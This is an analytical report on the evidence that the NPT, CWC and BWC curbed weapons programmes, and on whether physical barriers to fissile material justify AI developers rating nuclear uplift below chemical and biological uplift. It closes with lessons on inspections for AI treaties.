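Countries choose whether to join the NPT, so those that join may already be less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Researchers call this the selection problem. Because of it, comparing the two groups would misleadingly suggest that the treaty had cut the risk by more than 90%. A medical trial avoids the problem by assigning patients to a treatment at random, but nobody can assign countries to the NPT that way.

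*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of NPT member. Some never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure or to get nuclear technology, and then found inspections and the threat of sanctions too hard to get around. In a third group, a later government wanted a bomb, but leaving the treaty would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third groups but makes no difference to the first. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which states it restrains, because a state that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide it.

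Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* reviews scholars' explanations for joining, which include benefits that only members get. If a state joined to get reactor technology that it planned to misuse, its weapons programme would count against the treaty. The technology itself may also encourage states to seek weapons. In a journal issue introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons, but some of these states may have asked for the aid because they already wanted a bomb.

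### Comparing similar states

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which CSIS describes in detail. Of 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

They compared country-years, such as Brazil in 1985. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, then paired country-years that were very similar, both in that estimate and in other ways, but where one state had joined and the other had not. If two states seemed equally likely to join, a difference in their later behaviour is less likely to come from a difference in what they wanted.

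In a given year, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. In 1,000 country-years, that would mean about 67 with a weapons programme outside the treaty and 11 inside it, a reduction of 83%:

**1 − (1.14 ÷ 6.65) ≈ 0.83**

This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, and the effect is large. But matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result, but a weaker one could still explain part of the 83%.

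The figure is also less precise than its two decimal places imply. Bomb programmes are few and secret, so researchers who date or classify a handful of them differently can get different results. Almost every state had joined the treaty by the late 1990s, so there are few recent non-members to compare with members.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two reasons to expect the treaty to affect what states do. The treaty gives governments better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics can help hold a government to its commitments.

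In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow argues that states are unsure how well the treaty will work and judge it by its record, so they are more likely to comply after years with few violations and would be more likely to cheat if cheating became widespread. He supports this with Japan's repeated deliberations about a bomb and with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes. In an earlier working paper, Kaplow (2014) argued that the record matters more when a state's gains from complying depend on what others do. Japan, for example, has more reason than Portugal to care whether its neighbours are cheating.

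Kaplow's theory is plausible, but a general loss of interest in the bomb would also produce few violations followed by few new programmes. If he is right, an unpunished violation does harm beyond the country that committed it, and the treaty's supporters have an awkward incentive to keep quiet about violations.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, US President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. People often cite this gap as proof that the NPT succeeded.

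Kennedy's forecast is weak proof that the NPT restrained states, because he was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests. The forecast had also gone wrong before the NPT had much time to work. By 1975, only about seven states had tested a nuclear device or probably had a weapon. The NPT was then five years old, but West Germany and Italy ratified it only that year, and Japan did so in 1976.

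The record since 1975 is better evidence for the treaty. Far more countries could build a bomb now than could then, but only Pakistan, North Korea and, for a while, South Africa have joined the nuclear powers since. The treaty is one of several possible reasons the others have not.

### American pressure, allies and lack of interest

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller attributes the decline to the United States' decision, from 1976, to make military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb.

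Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. On this account, sanctions are imposed only on isolated regimes with little to lose, and their failure to stop programmes already under way is another selection effect that makes them look less effective than they are. A statistical analysis covering 1950 to 2000 supports this view.

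South Korea and Taiwan had both ratified the NPT by 1975 but still had weapons programmes, which they stopped because they feared losing American support. The treaty helped the United States threaten cheats more effectively, because it defined cheating and required inspections to look for it. Some reviewers of Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb*, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, objected to its treatment of the Soviet Union's role and of supply controls.

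*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) gives the Soviet Union a central role. It argues that both superpowers had learned how much trouble a newly nuclear ally could cause. Neither wanted to punish its allies alone, because the other might take advantage, so they colluded. They lacked the means to coerce every state, so they needed a bargain that most would accept voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman tested this argument on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

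Historians had some reservations. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), Leopoldo Nuti gave more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the approach of nuclear parity between the superpowers. The United States also relaxed its policy when it needed an ally. The forum quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme that Washington would "set that aside for the time being".

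Other scholars emphasize security as the main reason states build or forgo the bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that states build it only if they face a serious threat that no ally reliably protects them against, and if they can spend years developing it without being attacked. The book opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet his navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment for submarines, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state was pursuing a weapon.

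Brazil, Argentina and South Africa are evidence against crediting the NPT with most of the restraint. Brazil and Argentina ended their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's plants in the early 1990s, after both had returned to civilian rule, but Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. South Africa also dismantled its bombs before joining. In all three countries, membership confirmed a decision the government had already made, though it may have made that decision harder to reverse.

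The NPT therefore probably had a real effect, but smaller than the 83% suggests, and it depended on powerful governments being willing to act. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American policy with much of the success, including persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they had after the Cold War, but warn that the foundations of that policy are weakening. To keep sanctions useful, Miller (2019) recommends faster and more meaningful relief for states that make a deal. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, argues that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation on which the NPT has relied. If so, estimates based on past decades may overstate the treaty's effect in the next one.

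### Counting chemical and biological programmes

No estimate for the other two treaties deserves as much confidence as Fuhrmann and Lupu's. One reason is that researchers disagree about which countries had the weapons. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traced the entries in Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang's 2014 dataset to their original sources and built a new dataset.

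| States that | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

The slightly different periods explain little of the gap. Poor Toulabi found that many entries rested on a single unverified allegation, usually from the US government, that later publications had repeated until it looked like common knowledge. Horowitz and Narang listed Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons, although one of their sources had called an Afghan capability highly unlikely. They also listed Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although the report they cited found that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991.

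Poor Toulabi's corrections are convincing, but a stricter standard of proof makes it easier to miss a well-hidden programme. Albania is on neither list, though it later declared a chemical stockpile to the OPCW.

### Did the CWC end chemical weapons programmes?

The best evidence that the CWC changed what states did is that inspectors watched them destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But the treaty did not cause all of this destruction, because some was already planned. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

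Many smaller programmes also ended before the convention opened for signature in 1993. Poor Toulabi dates the end of possession to 1957 for Britain, 1988 for France and 1991 for Iran, Iraq and Yugoslavia. No new state has started pursuing chemical weapons since the 1980s. The convention took effect in 1997, so it cannot have caused all these changes, although the prospect of a ban may have helped. France, for example, continued research after 1988 to keep the option of resuming production until a ban was in place, and ended that research in 1993.

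The timing of disarmament after 1993 fits better with the treaty having had an effect. China, India, South Korea and the United States count as possessors until 1997, when the convention took effect. Poor Toulabi lists only Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria as still possessing chemical weapons by the end of 2010. Russia was destroying its declared stock under inspection, and the other three were outside the CWC. States that wanted to keep the weapons had good reason not to join, which explains part of this pattern. But India and South Korea gave up existing stockpiles, which is harder to dismiss as a promise that required no sacrifice.

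An alternative explanation is that chemical weapons aren't very useful. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay by a military historian, argues that they add little to a modern, mobile army, which can protect its own troops and usually achieve more with explosives. On this view, the great powers banned a weapon they no longer needed. Chemical weapons still work against civilians and poorly equipped fighters, and Iraq used them against such targets in the 1980s, as did Syria after 2012.

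This explains the great powers' behaviour well, but not that of weaker armies. Many governments have fought rebels or badly equipped neighbours since 1997, and very few have used chemical weapons. Some lacked the means, and others probably feared the reaction, which is stronger because most people regard gas as shameful. Syria and Russia both deny using chemical weapons, so they evidently expect that admitting it would harm them. A norm can make using a weapon more damaging to the user even if it doesn't prevent every attack.

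The usefulness of the weapons could also change. In *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, Tucker (2010) warned that new kinds of warfare, new technology and the spread of the chemical industry were eroding the norm against chemical weapons. Syria's attacks a few years later showed he was right to worry, though they used old agents. The US National Defense University's press (NDU Press 2020) suggests that China and Russia may value chemical and biological agents for operations short of open war, because such attacks are hard to trace.

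### Did the BWC prevent biological weapons programmes?

The dates in Poor Toulabi's list of biological weapons programmes weaken the case that the BWC succeeded, although its supporters could point to how short the list is. Britain, France, Canada and the United States had all ended their programmes before the treaty took effect in 1975. Seven other states had one at some time afterwards: Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, Rhodesia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. South Africa started its programme in 1981, six years after joining the BWC, and the Soviet Union vastly expanded its programme while it was a member.

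Poor Toulabi lists four states as still having biological programmes after 2010. Russia and North Korea are members of the BWC, while Egypt and Israel are not. BWC membership therefore separates states suspected of having programmes from other states much less clearly than CWC membership does. All four cases are uncertain, and Russia denies having biological weapons.

Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they also suspected Libya of having one that, as inspectors found after 2003, did not exist. If a state hides its programme successfully, researchers will record it as compliant. A statistical comparison of BWC members and non-members would therefore measure detection as well as behaviour, and comparing members only with similar non-members would not correct for that.

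The treaty may still have helped in ways that such a list doesn't capture. It gave scientists and officials a legal reason to refuse weapons work and forced the Soviet Union to hide its programme behind civilian institutes. Secrecy made the programme harder to run, but it also kept other governments from reacting to it. Nobody knows how many smaller countries considered a biological weapons programme and decided against it because of the ban.

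### Do states switch from one weapon to another?

If states treat chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", success in limiting nuclear weapons could push some of them towards these alternatives. In support of this idea, Horowitz and Narang found that states with nuclear weapons were far less likely to pursue or possess chemical or biological weapons.

Poor Toulabi repeated the test with corrected data in *Do States Treat Chemical and Biological Weapons as a 'Poor Man's Atomic Bomb'?* (2021) and no longer found support for that idea. Many of the countries he removed from the list were poor and had no nuclear weapons, so false allegations against them had helped create the pattern. Most real programmes were also too small to replace a nuclear deterrent. South Africa and Rhodesia, for instance, mainly wanted weapons for assassination and sabotage.

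Iraq is an exception. Its officials told inspectors that the biological programme was a stopgap because a nuclear weapon would take so long. Egypt also links the weapons, at least in diplomacy, by refusing to join the CWC while Israel stays outside the NPT. Some governments may switch from one type of weapon to another, but the data do not show that states in general do, and the NPT's success probably did not weaken the other two treaties.

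### Ranking the evidence

| Treaty | Evidence that it changed behaviour | Likely size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| CWC | Strongest: inspectors watched states destroy their stockpiles | Moderate, since many programmes had already ended |
| NPT | Good but disputed: statistics and case histories, both open to selection | Probably the largest |
| BWC | Weak: few known programmes, but poor detection | Unknown |

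The CWC comes first because its members destroyed their declared chemical weapons under inspection, and they probably would not have done so as completely without the treaty. The statistical research on the NPT is much better, but the NPT's main achievement is that states did not build nuclear weapons, which is harder to attribute to a treaty.

The NPT's effect may still be larger, because states have stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than chemical ones. Furmanski (2015) points out that nuclear weapons work in any weather and against almost any target, and that there is no effective defence once they explode. If the NPT kept even two or three states from building them, it may have mattered more than destroying a large stock of ageing gas shells.

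The chemical and biological bans seem to have stronger norms than the nuclear one, but this is weak evidence of how much the treaties changed what states did, because a norm is easier to uphold when few armies want the weapon. No government claims a right to possess chemical or biological weapons, whereas the NPT accepts five nuclear arsenals. For the BWC, the norm is most of the evidence, and the Soviet Union publicly endorsed that norm throughout the period when it was violating it.

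## Do nuclear controls justify rating AI's nuclear uplift lower?

Nuclear controls only partly justify a lower rating. Fissile material is very hard to make and usually well guarded, so AI advice probably adds less to the danger of nuclear terrorism than to that of biological terrorism. IAEA inspections do little to support this conclusion, because they monitor governments rather than prevent theft. The conclusion is also much weaker for a government that can already get the material, since even a little extra knowledge might help it build a weapon.

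### The argument and who makes it

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI model supplies knowledge.
2. Most people who want a nuclear weapon lack fissile material, and this stops them more than a lack of knowledge does.
3. Institutions guard that material.
4. AI therefore adds little to the nuclear danger.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, comes closest to making the whole argument in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). It says that "inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks" set the nuclear field apart from biosecurity and cybersecurity, and that the main obstacle is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". It therefore suggests that testing the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. That conclusion would benefit the Forum's members, but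 the Forum developed its view in workshops with nuclear security experts and calls its findings preliminary.

OpenAI's reasoning is different. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests each major new model it releases for a list of dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons from that list to a group of subjects for further research. It mentioned physical barriers such as access to fissile material, but also said that the expertise needed for a working weapon is "significant, and classified". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats this passage almost word for word, and mentions only biological and chemical threats in its two upper tiers of weapons risk.

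The point about classified expertise fits badly with the second premise. If secret knowledge is one of the obstacles, a model that could work it out would remove that obstacle. Secrecy protects well against a model that only repeats public documents, but less well as models get better at solving new problems.

OpenAI also does not draw the argument's conclusion. It cites the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment to explain why outsiders without security clearance cannot fully study nuclear weapons development. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. It does not specify which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but its explanation suggests measurement. If so, their absence from the list of tracked capabilities is not evidence that AI's nuclear risk is low.

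Anthropic and Google give less explanation. As of April, the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only chemical and biological weapons. In a post about its safety testing, Anthropic said it focused early on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies one set of thresholds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so Google does not formally rate nuclear uplift lower.

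### Which barrier stops whom

The third premise combines several kinds of protection that work against different people.

| Barrier | Effect on a terrorist group | Effect on a government |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Indirect: good accounts help a site notice a theft | May expose the diversion of declared material |
| Guards, vaults and alarms | The main obstacle to theft | Almost none, because the guards work for the government |
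| Difficulty of making fissile material | Practically rules it out | Costs years and a lot of money, but several have managed it |

IAEA inspectors cannot arrest a thief, and weeks or months can pass between their visits to a site. Their accounts of nuclear material at large plants are too imprecise to reveal every small loss.

Each government is responsible for protecting its own nuclear material from theft. The main treaty on this, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, took effect in 1987 and at first dealt mainly with material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended its rules to cover civilian material used or stored within a country and the protection of nuclear plants from sabotage.

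The convention sorts material into categories, and the most dangerous gets the strictest protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the top category starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. These amounts are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities, so the strictest rules apply well before a store holds what the agency counts as enough for one bomb. Sites also use several independent layers of protection, which are meant to detect intruders early and delay them until armed guards arrive.

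The convention has no inspectors, and the IAEA sends experts to review a country's nuclear security only at that country's request. The convention also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to secure such material, but nobody inspects the result.

Nuclear security can fail even in rich countries. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, and painted slogans on the outside wall of the storage building. They did not get inside, which supports having several layers of security, but the outer layers failed against people with no weapons and no inside help.

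Making fissile material would be a hard engineering problem even without guards or treaties, and no terrorist group is known to have done it. A group that wanted a nuclear weapon would therefore have to steal the material, buy it from a thief or persuade a government to hand it over. Institutions and governments' self-interest block these three routes.

The third premise is therefore true for terrorists if "institutions" means guards and vaults, but mostly false if it means the NPT and its inspectors. For governments, nearly the reverse is true, because inspectors may expose a diversion that guards would not prevent.

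### A worked example

Suppose an attempt to make a weapon succeeds only if the group has both enough knowledge and the necessary material, and that these are independent of each other:

**chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of getting the material**

Now suppose AI raises the first chance from 0.2 to 0.4. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example.

| Chance of getting the material | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
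|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first row could describe a nuclear weapon, and the last row could describe a weapon whose ingredients are easy to get. The same AI model adds 50 times as much danger in the last row as in the first. The core of the argument is therefore sound, because knowledge is of little use to someone who cannot get the material.

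In the middle row, nuclear controls lapse and the chance of getting material rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The nuclear uplift grows tenfold, although the model is unchanged. A test of the model alone would miss this increase because it measures only the information the model can provide. AI doubles the chance of success in all three rows, so a developer that reported only relative uplift would give the same figure for each.

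A fair rating also has to consider how much harm each weapon could do. If the nuclear weapon in the first row would kill 100,000 people, AI adds 200 expected deaths per attempt:

**0.002 × 100,000 = 200**

If the weapon in the last row would kill 2,000 people, AI also adds 200 expected deaths (0.1 × 2,000). If it would kill only 100, AI adds 10, and nuclear uplift is more dangerous despite the scarce material. A biological weapon that started a pandemic could kill far more than 100,000, so the argument for rating nuclear uplift lower is strongest when we compare nuclear with biological weapons. It is much less clear that nuclear uplift should rank below chemical uplift.

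The number for knowledge is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. So although the average score was two and a half times as high with the model, the chance of success may have risen much less, or not at all.

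Anthropic adds that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into results. If it matters a lot, written advice would raise the first number in the formula by less than a knowledge test suggests. This would lower the estimated uplift for every kind of weapon, so it isn't a reason to rate nuclear uplift lower than the rest.

### Does AI affect only knowledge?

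The example assumes that AI does not change access to nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum doubts this, although it says nuclear security reduces the risk. Its experts worried that AI could help an attacker use scattered public information to find weaknesses in a site's security, plan an attack, or deceive the staff. They described these as theoretical possibilities and reported no cases of anyone using AI in these ways.

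The first worry is the most specific to nuclear sites. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about its safety and operations. This openness was less risky when people had to request documents and read through them by hand.

Suppose AI doubled the chance of getting the material as well, from 0.01 to 0.02. The chance of success would rise from 0.002 to 0.008:

**0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008**

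The increase is 0.006, three times the increase in the example when AI affected only knowledge. The nuclear uplift is still far below the 0.1 in the last row, so only a large effect on access would overturn the ranking.

AI could also help the defenders. A site's staff could use it to find what an outsider might work out from public documents, then remove the most revealing ones. Whether AI makes theft easier on balance depends on how quickly sites do this. The industry is heavily regulated and slow to change, which helps keep vaults locked but may not help sites respond quickly.

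The argument doesn't apply to two other dangers, because neither requires fissile material for a bomb. One is sabotage of a nuclear plant, which the Forum's experts ranked with theft among the most severe outcomes. The other is a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological threats as one research subject, but the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium is a reason for confidence only about nuclear weapons.

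The assumption is weakest for governments. A state that wants fissile material usually has to make it, which is largely an engineering problem. Libya, for example, had centrifuge parts from the Khan network but too few skilled engineers. Better knowledge would help such a country get the material, so knowledge and material are not separate obstacles. An AI model that could do some of the missing engineers' work would affect both numbers in the formula.

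A government that already has the material is a different case again. Suppose its chance of access is 0.9 and AI raises its chance of having the knowledge only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.85:

**0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045**

That is more than 20 times the terrorist group's 0.002. The figure could easily be too high, since a government with a nuclear programme has its own specialists and may learn nothing from a commercial model. It could also abandon the programme for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as fear of an attack. But the gap shows that a low rating for terrorists cannot simply be extended to states.

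The developers' thresholds mostly concern smaller actors. Google's refer to "low to medium resourced actors". In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Its April 2026 policy does not replace that threshold with one that names nuclear weapons. The closest is a general threshold for AI that could automate the work of large research teams, which lists weapons development as one field where this would be dangerous. Anthropic's tests for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

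### The chemical test

We can check whether treaties and inspectors influence these ratings by looking at chemical weapons, because the CWC has both a total ban and inspectors. If strong institutions were the reason for a low rating, developers should also rate chemical uplift low and mention the CWC when they do.

Biological weapons have the weakest institutional controls, the lowest physical barrier and the greatest potential for harm. All three explanations therefore predict a high rating, so the biological case can't show which one is right.

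| Developer | Nuclear | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research subject | Tracked together with biological, but biological tests come first |
| Anthropic | Not in the weapons thresholds of its main policy | Same thresholds as biological, but lower priority |
| Google | Same thresholds as the other three | Same thresholds as the other three |

OpenAI and Anthropic both give chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones, but neither cites the CWC or the OPCW's inspections as a reason. OpenAI cites the greater potential severity of biological threats and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. Anthropic argues that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, "providing detection opportunities before catastrophic thresholds are reached".

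In their written policies, OpenAI and Anthropic also pay more attention to chemical than to nuclear uplift, although chemical weapons have the stricter ban. This is good evidence that treaties and inspectors do not drive the ratings. The scale of a possible attack and the physical barriers to making the weapon explain them better. Chemical weapons rank above nuclear ones because their ingredients are much easier to get than plutonium, and below biological ones because a chemical attack cannot spread from person to person.

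A defender of the institutional explanation could rightly reply that the CWC's institutions are the wrong kind. OPCW inspectors check declarations but do not guard chemicals, and nobody could put the raw materials of the plastics industry in vaults. This reply narrows the claim considerably. Only institutions that lock up a material could justify a low nuclear rating, and they can lock it up only because it is scarce.

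Anthropic's point about detection also depends on a domestic institution, such as the police, investigating the first small attack and stopping the group before the next. In Japan, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and the police did not stop it before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a non-state group that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, a large fortune, its own land and buildings, and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. Few terrorist groups have had as much money, expertise and privacy.

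Members of the group reportedly looked for uranium in Australia and asked about buying a nuclear warhead in Russia. They got neither enriched uranium nor a warhead, so it made no difference how much they knew about bomb design. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and also failed. Both cases support the second premise, though we can't tell from them whether the difficulty of making the material or the guards around it mattered more.

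Aum Shinrikyo also tried several times to carry out biological attacks, but no deaths from them have been confirmed. It released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The toll was far lower than Asahara wanted and lower than that of some attacks with ordinary explosives.

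International institutions did almost nothing to stop the group. The CWC had not yet taken effect, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until the month after the subway attack. Police were wary of investigating a religious organisation. They had evidence linking the group to sarin before March 1995 and were preparing a raid, but the group attacked first. Anthropic reasonably expects that a series of smaller attacks would give the authorities a chance to step in, but the Japanese police did not act in time to prevent the second sarin attack, even though it came nine months after the first.

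The chemical and biological efforts were limited less by rules and police than by problems within the group. Its scientists had academic training but little experience of weapons work. They worked in secret, so they could not ask outside specialists for help, and their leader pressed them for quick results and did not welcome bad news. Members who doubted the project had good reason to keep quiet, because the group killed people who tried to leave.

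Some of Aum Shinrikyo's troubles seem to have come from lacking the kind of advice an experienced colleague gives, which a capable AI model might supply without alerting anyone. For those troubles, this seems more likely than the alternative reading, that more information would not have helped because the group already had educated people and access to libraries. But a model could not have made Asahara patient or his followers honest with him. Aum is also only one group, and a better-run one might have done more harm with the same resources.

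The case is clearer for nuclear weapons, because a good adviser might have improved the group's chemical and biological work but could not have given it fissile material.

### Physical barriers and the limits of a fixed rating

Supporters of a low nuclear rating have a strong reply to these objections. They argue that they don't need the third premise, because the physical barrier would hold without any treaty and no advice removes it for a small group. On this view, the failures of nuclear treaties that critics point to don't undermine the case for a low rating.

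The reply works for a group that would have to make its own material. It does not cover theft, because governments have already made and stored such material, and a thief who steals highly enriched uranium does not need an enrichment plant. The low rating for terrorists therefore depends on both the physical difficulty of making the material and the institutional protections against stealing it, and only those protections can disappear quickly.

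Control of nuclear material came close to failing after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Guards at some nuclear sites went unpaid, and many sites had poor records and weak fences because the Soviet system had relied on closed borders and fear of the police. In December 1994, Czech police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, apparently from Russia, which was about a tenth of a significant quantity. The United States spent years paying for better locks, fences and record-keeping at former Soviet sites. Anyone who had put the chance of theft at 0.01 in 1990 should have raised it within a few years, and should also have raised their estimate of how much any new source of nuclear knowledge could add to the risk.

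The same reasoning applies when inspectors lose access, but the size of the change depends on the actor. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025. This does not mean that Iran has stopped guarding it, so the chance that a terrorist group could get some has probably risen only a little, and any increase is mainly because nobody outside Iran would notice a theft. Without inspections, other countries would also get much less warning before the Iranian government built a bomb, so the government's possible use of AI deserves more attention than before. However, its scientists' existing expertise limits how much a model could add.

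OpenAI's definition of nuclear uplift depends on this kind of warning, because it covers AI that could enable or significantly accelerate the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". A project needs less skill to remain undetected where there are no inspectors, so a model that fell below OpenAI's threshold in a well-inspected country could exceed it in one without inspections.

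Developers could make such revisions during their existing reviews. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and OpenAI reconsiders its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. But developers who review only new models would miss a change in the security of nuclear material. They could reduce this risk by recording which barrier each low rating depends on. A rating based on the difficulty of enrichment would rarely need to change, while one based on guards or inspections would need checking after a war or the collapse of a government.

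A low rating also doesn't have to mean weak safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a filter, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, that separated worrying from harmless nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic already uses the filter on conversations with Claude. The separate framework it publishes to comply with Californian law also covers nuclear and radiological threats. Such measures are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so they make sense even if the chance of misuse is very small.

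These filters are also institutional controls, and they can lapse like the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A missing filter matters most for biological weapons because they have the lowest physical barrier. A similar gap in a nuclear filter would probably do less harm, as long as fissile material stayed out of reach.

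## What do the three treaties teach about designing AI treaties?

An AI treaty would be easiest to verify if it limited large training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count. Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way. But developers need less computing power each year to train an equally capable model, so a fixed limit on training would go out of date, much as a fixed list of chemicals does. A treaty would also need inspections that rival governments could accept, and disagreement over inspections has stopped more arms control deals than any technical problem.

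### Why states refuse inspections

Arms races are expensive, and states could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the others will cheat. Inspections could remove this fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal is therefore possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage worth breaking the deal for.

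In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches for it. If the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold only if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. It pays k to try, succeeds with probability λ, and is better off by G if it succeeds than if it is caught. The left side is what it expects to lose. S is the value of the deal, and so the largest reward the watcher could offer for compliance. The cheat loses this reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the watcher detects a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, gives future gains and losses a little less weight.

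Suppose S is 20, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and ignore δ. These numbers are invented.

| Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11% |
| 150 | 67% |
| 250 | No deal is possible |

If the two states need only an 11% chance of detection and satellites can provide it, they don't need inspectors. A 67% chance would probably require inspectors, and the states would then have to worry about what else the inspectors would see.

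Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

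Their third case is Iraq. They say it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This is persuasive for the late 1990s, when Iraq had few banned weapons left, but it does not fit 1991, when guards kept inspectors at the gate while a convoy took enrichment equipment out the back.

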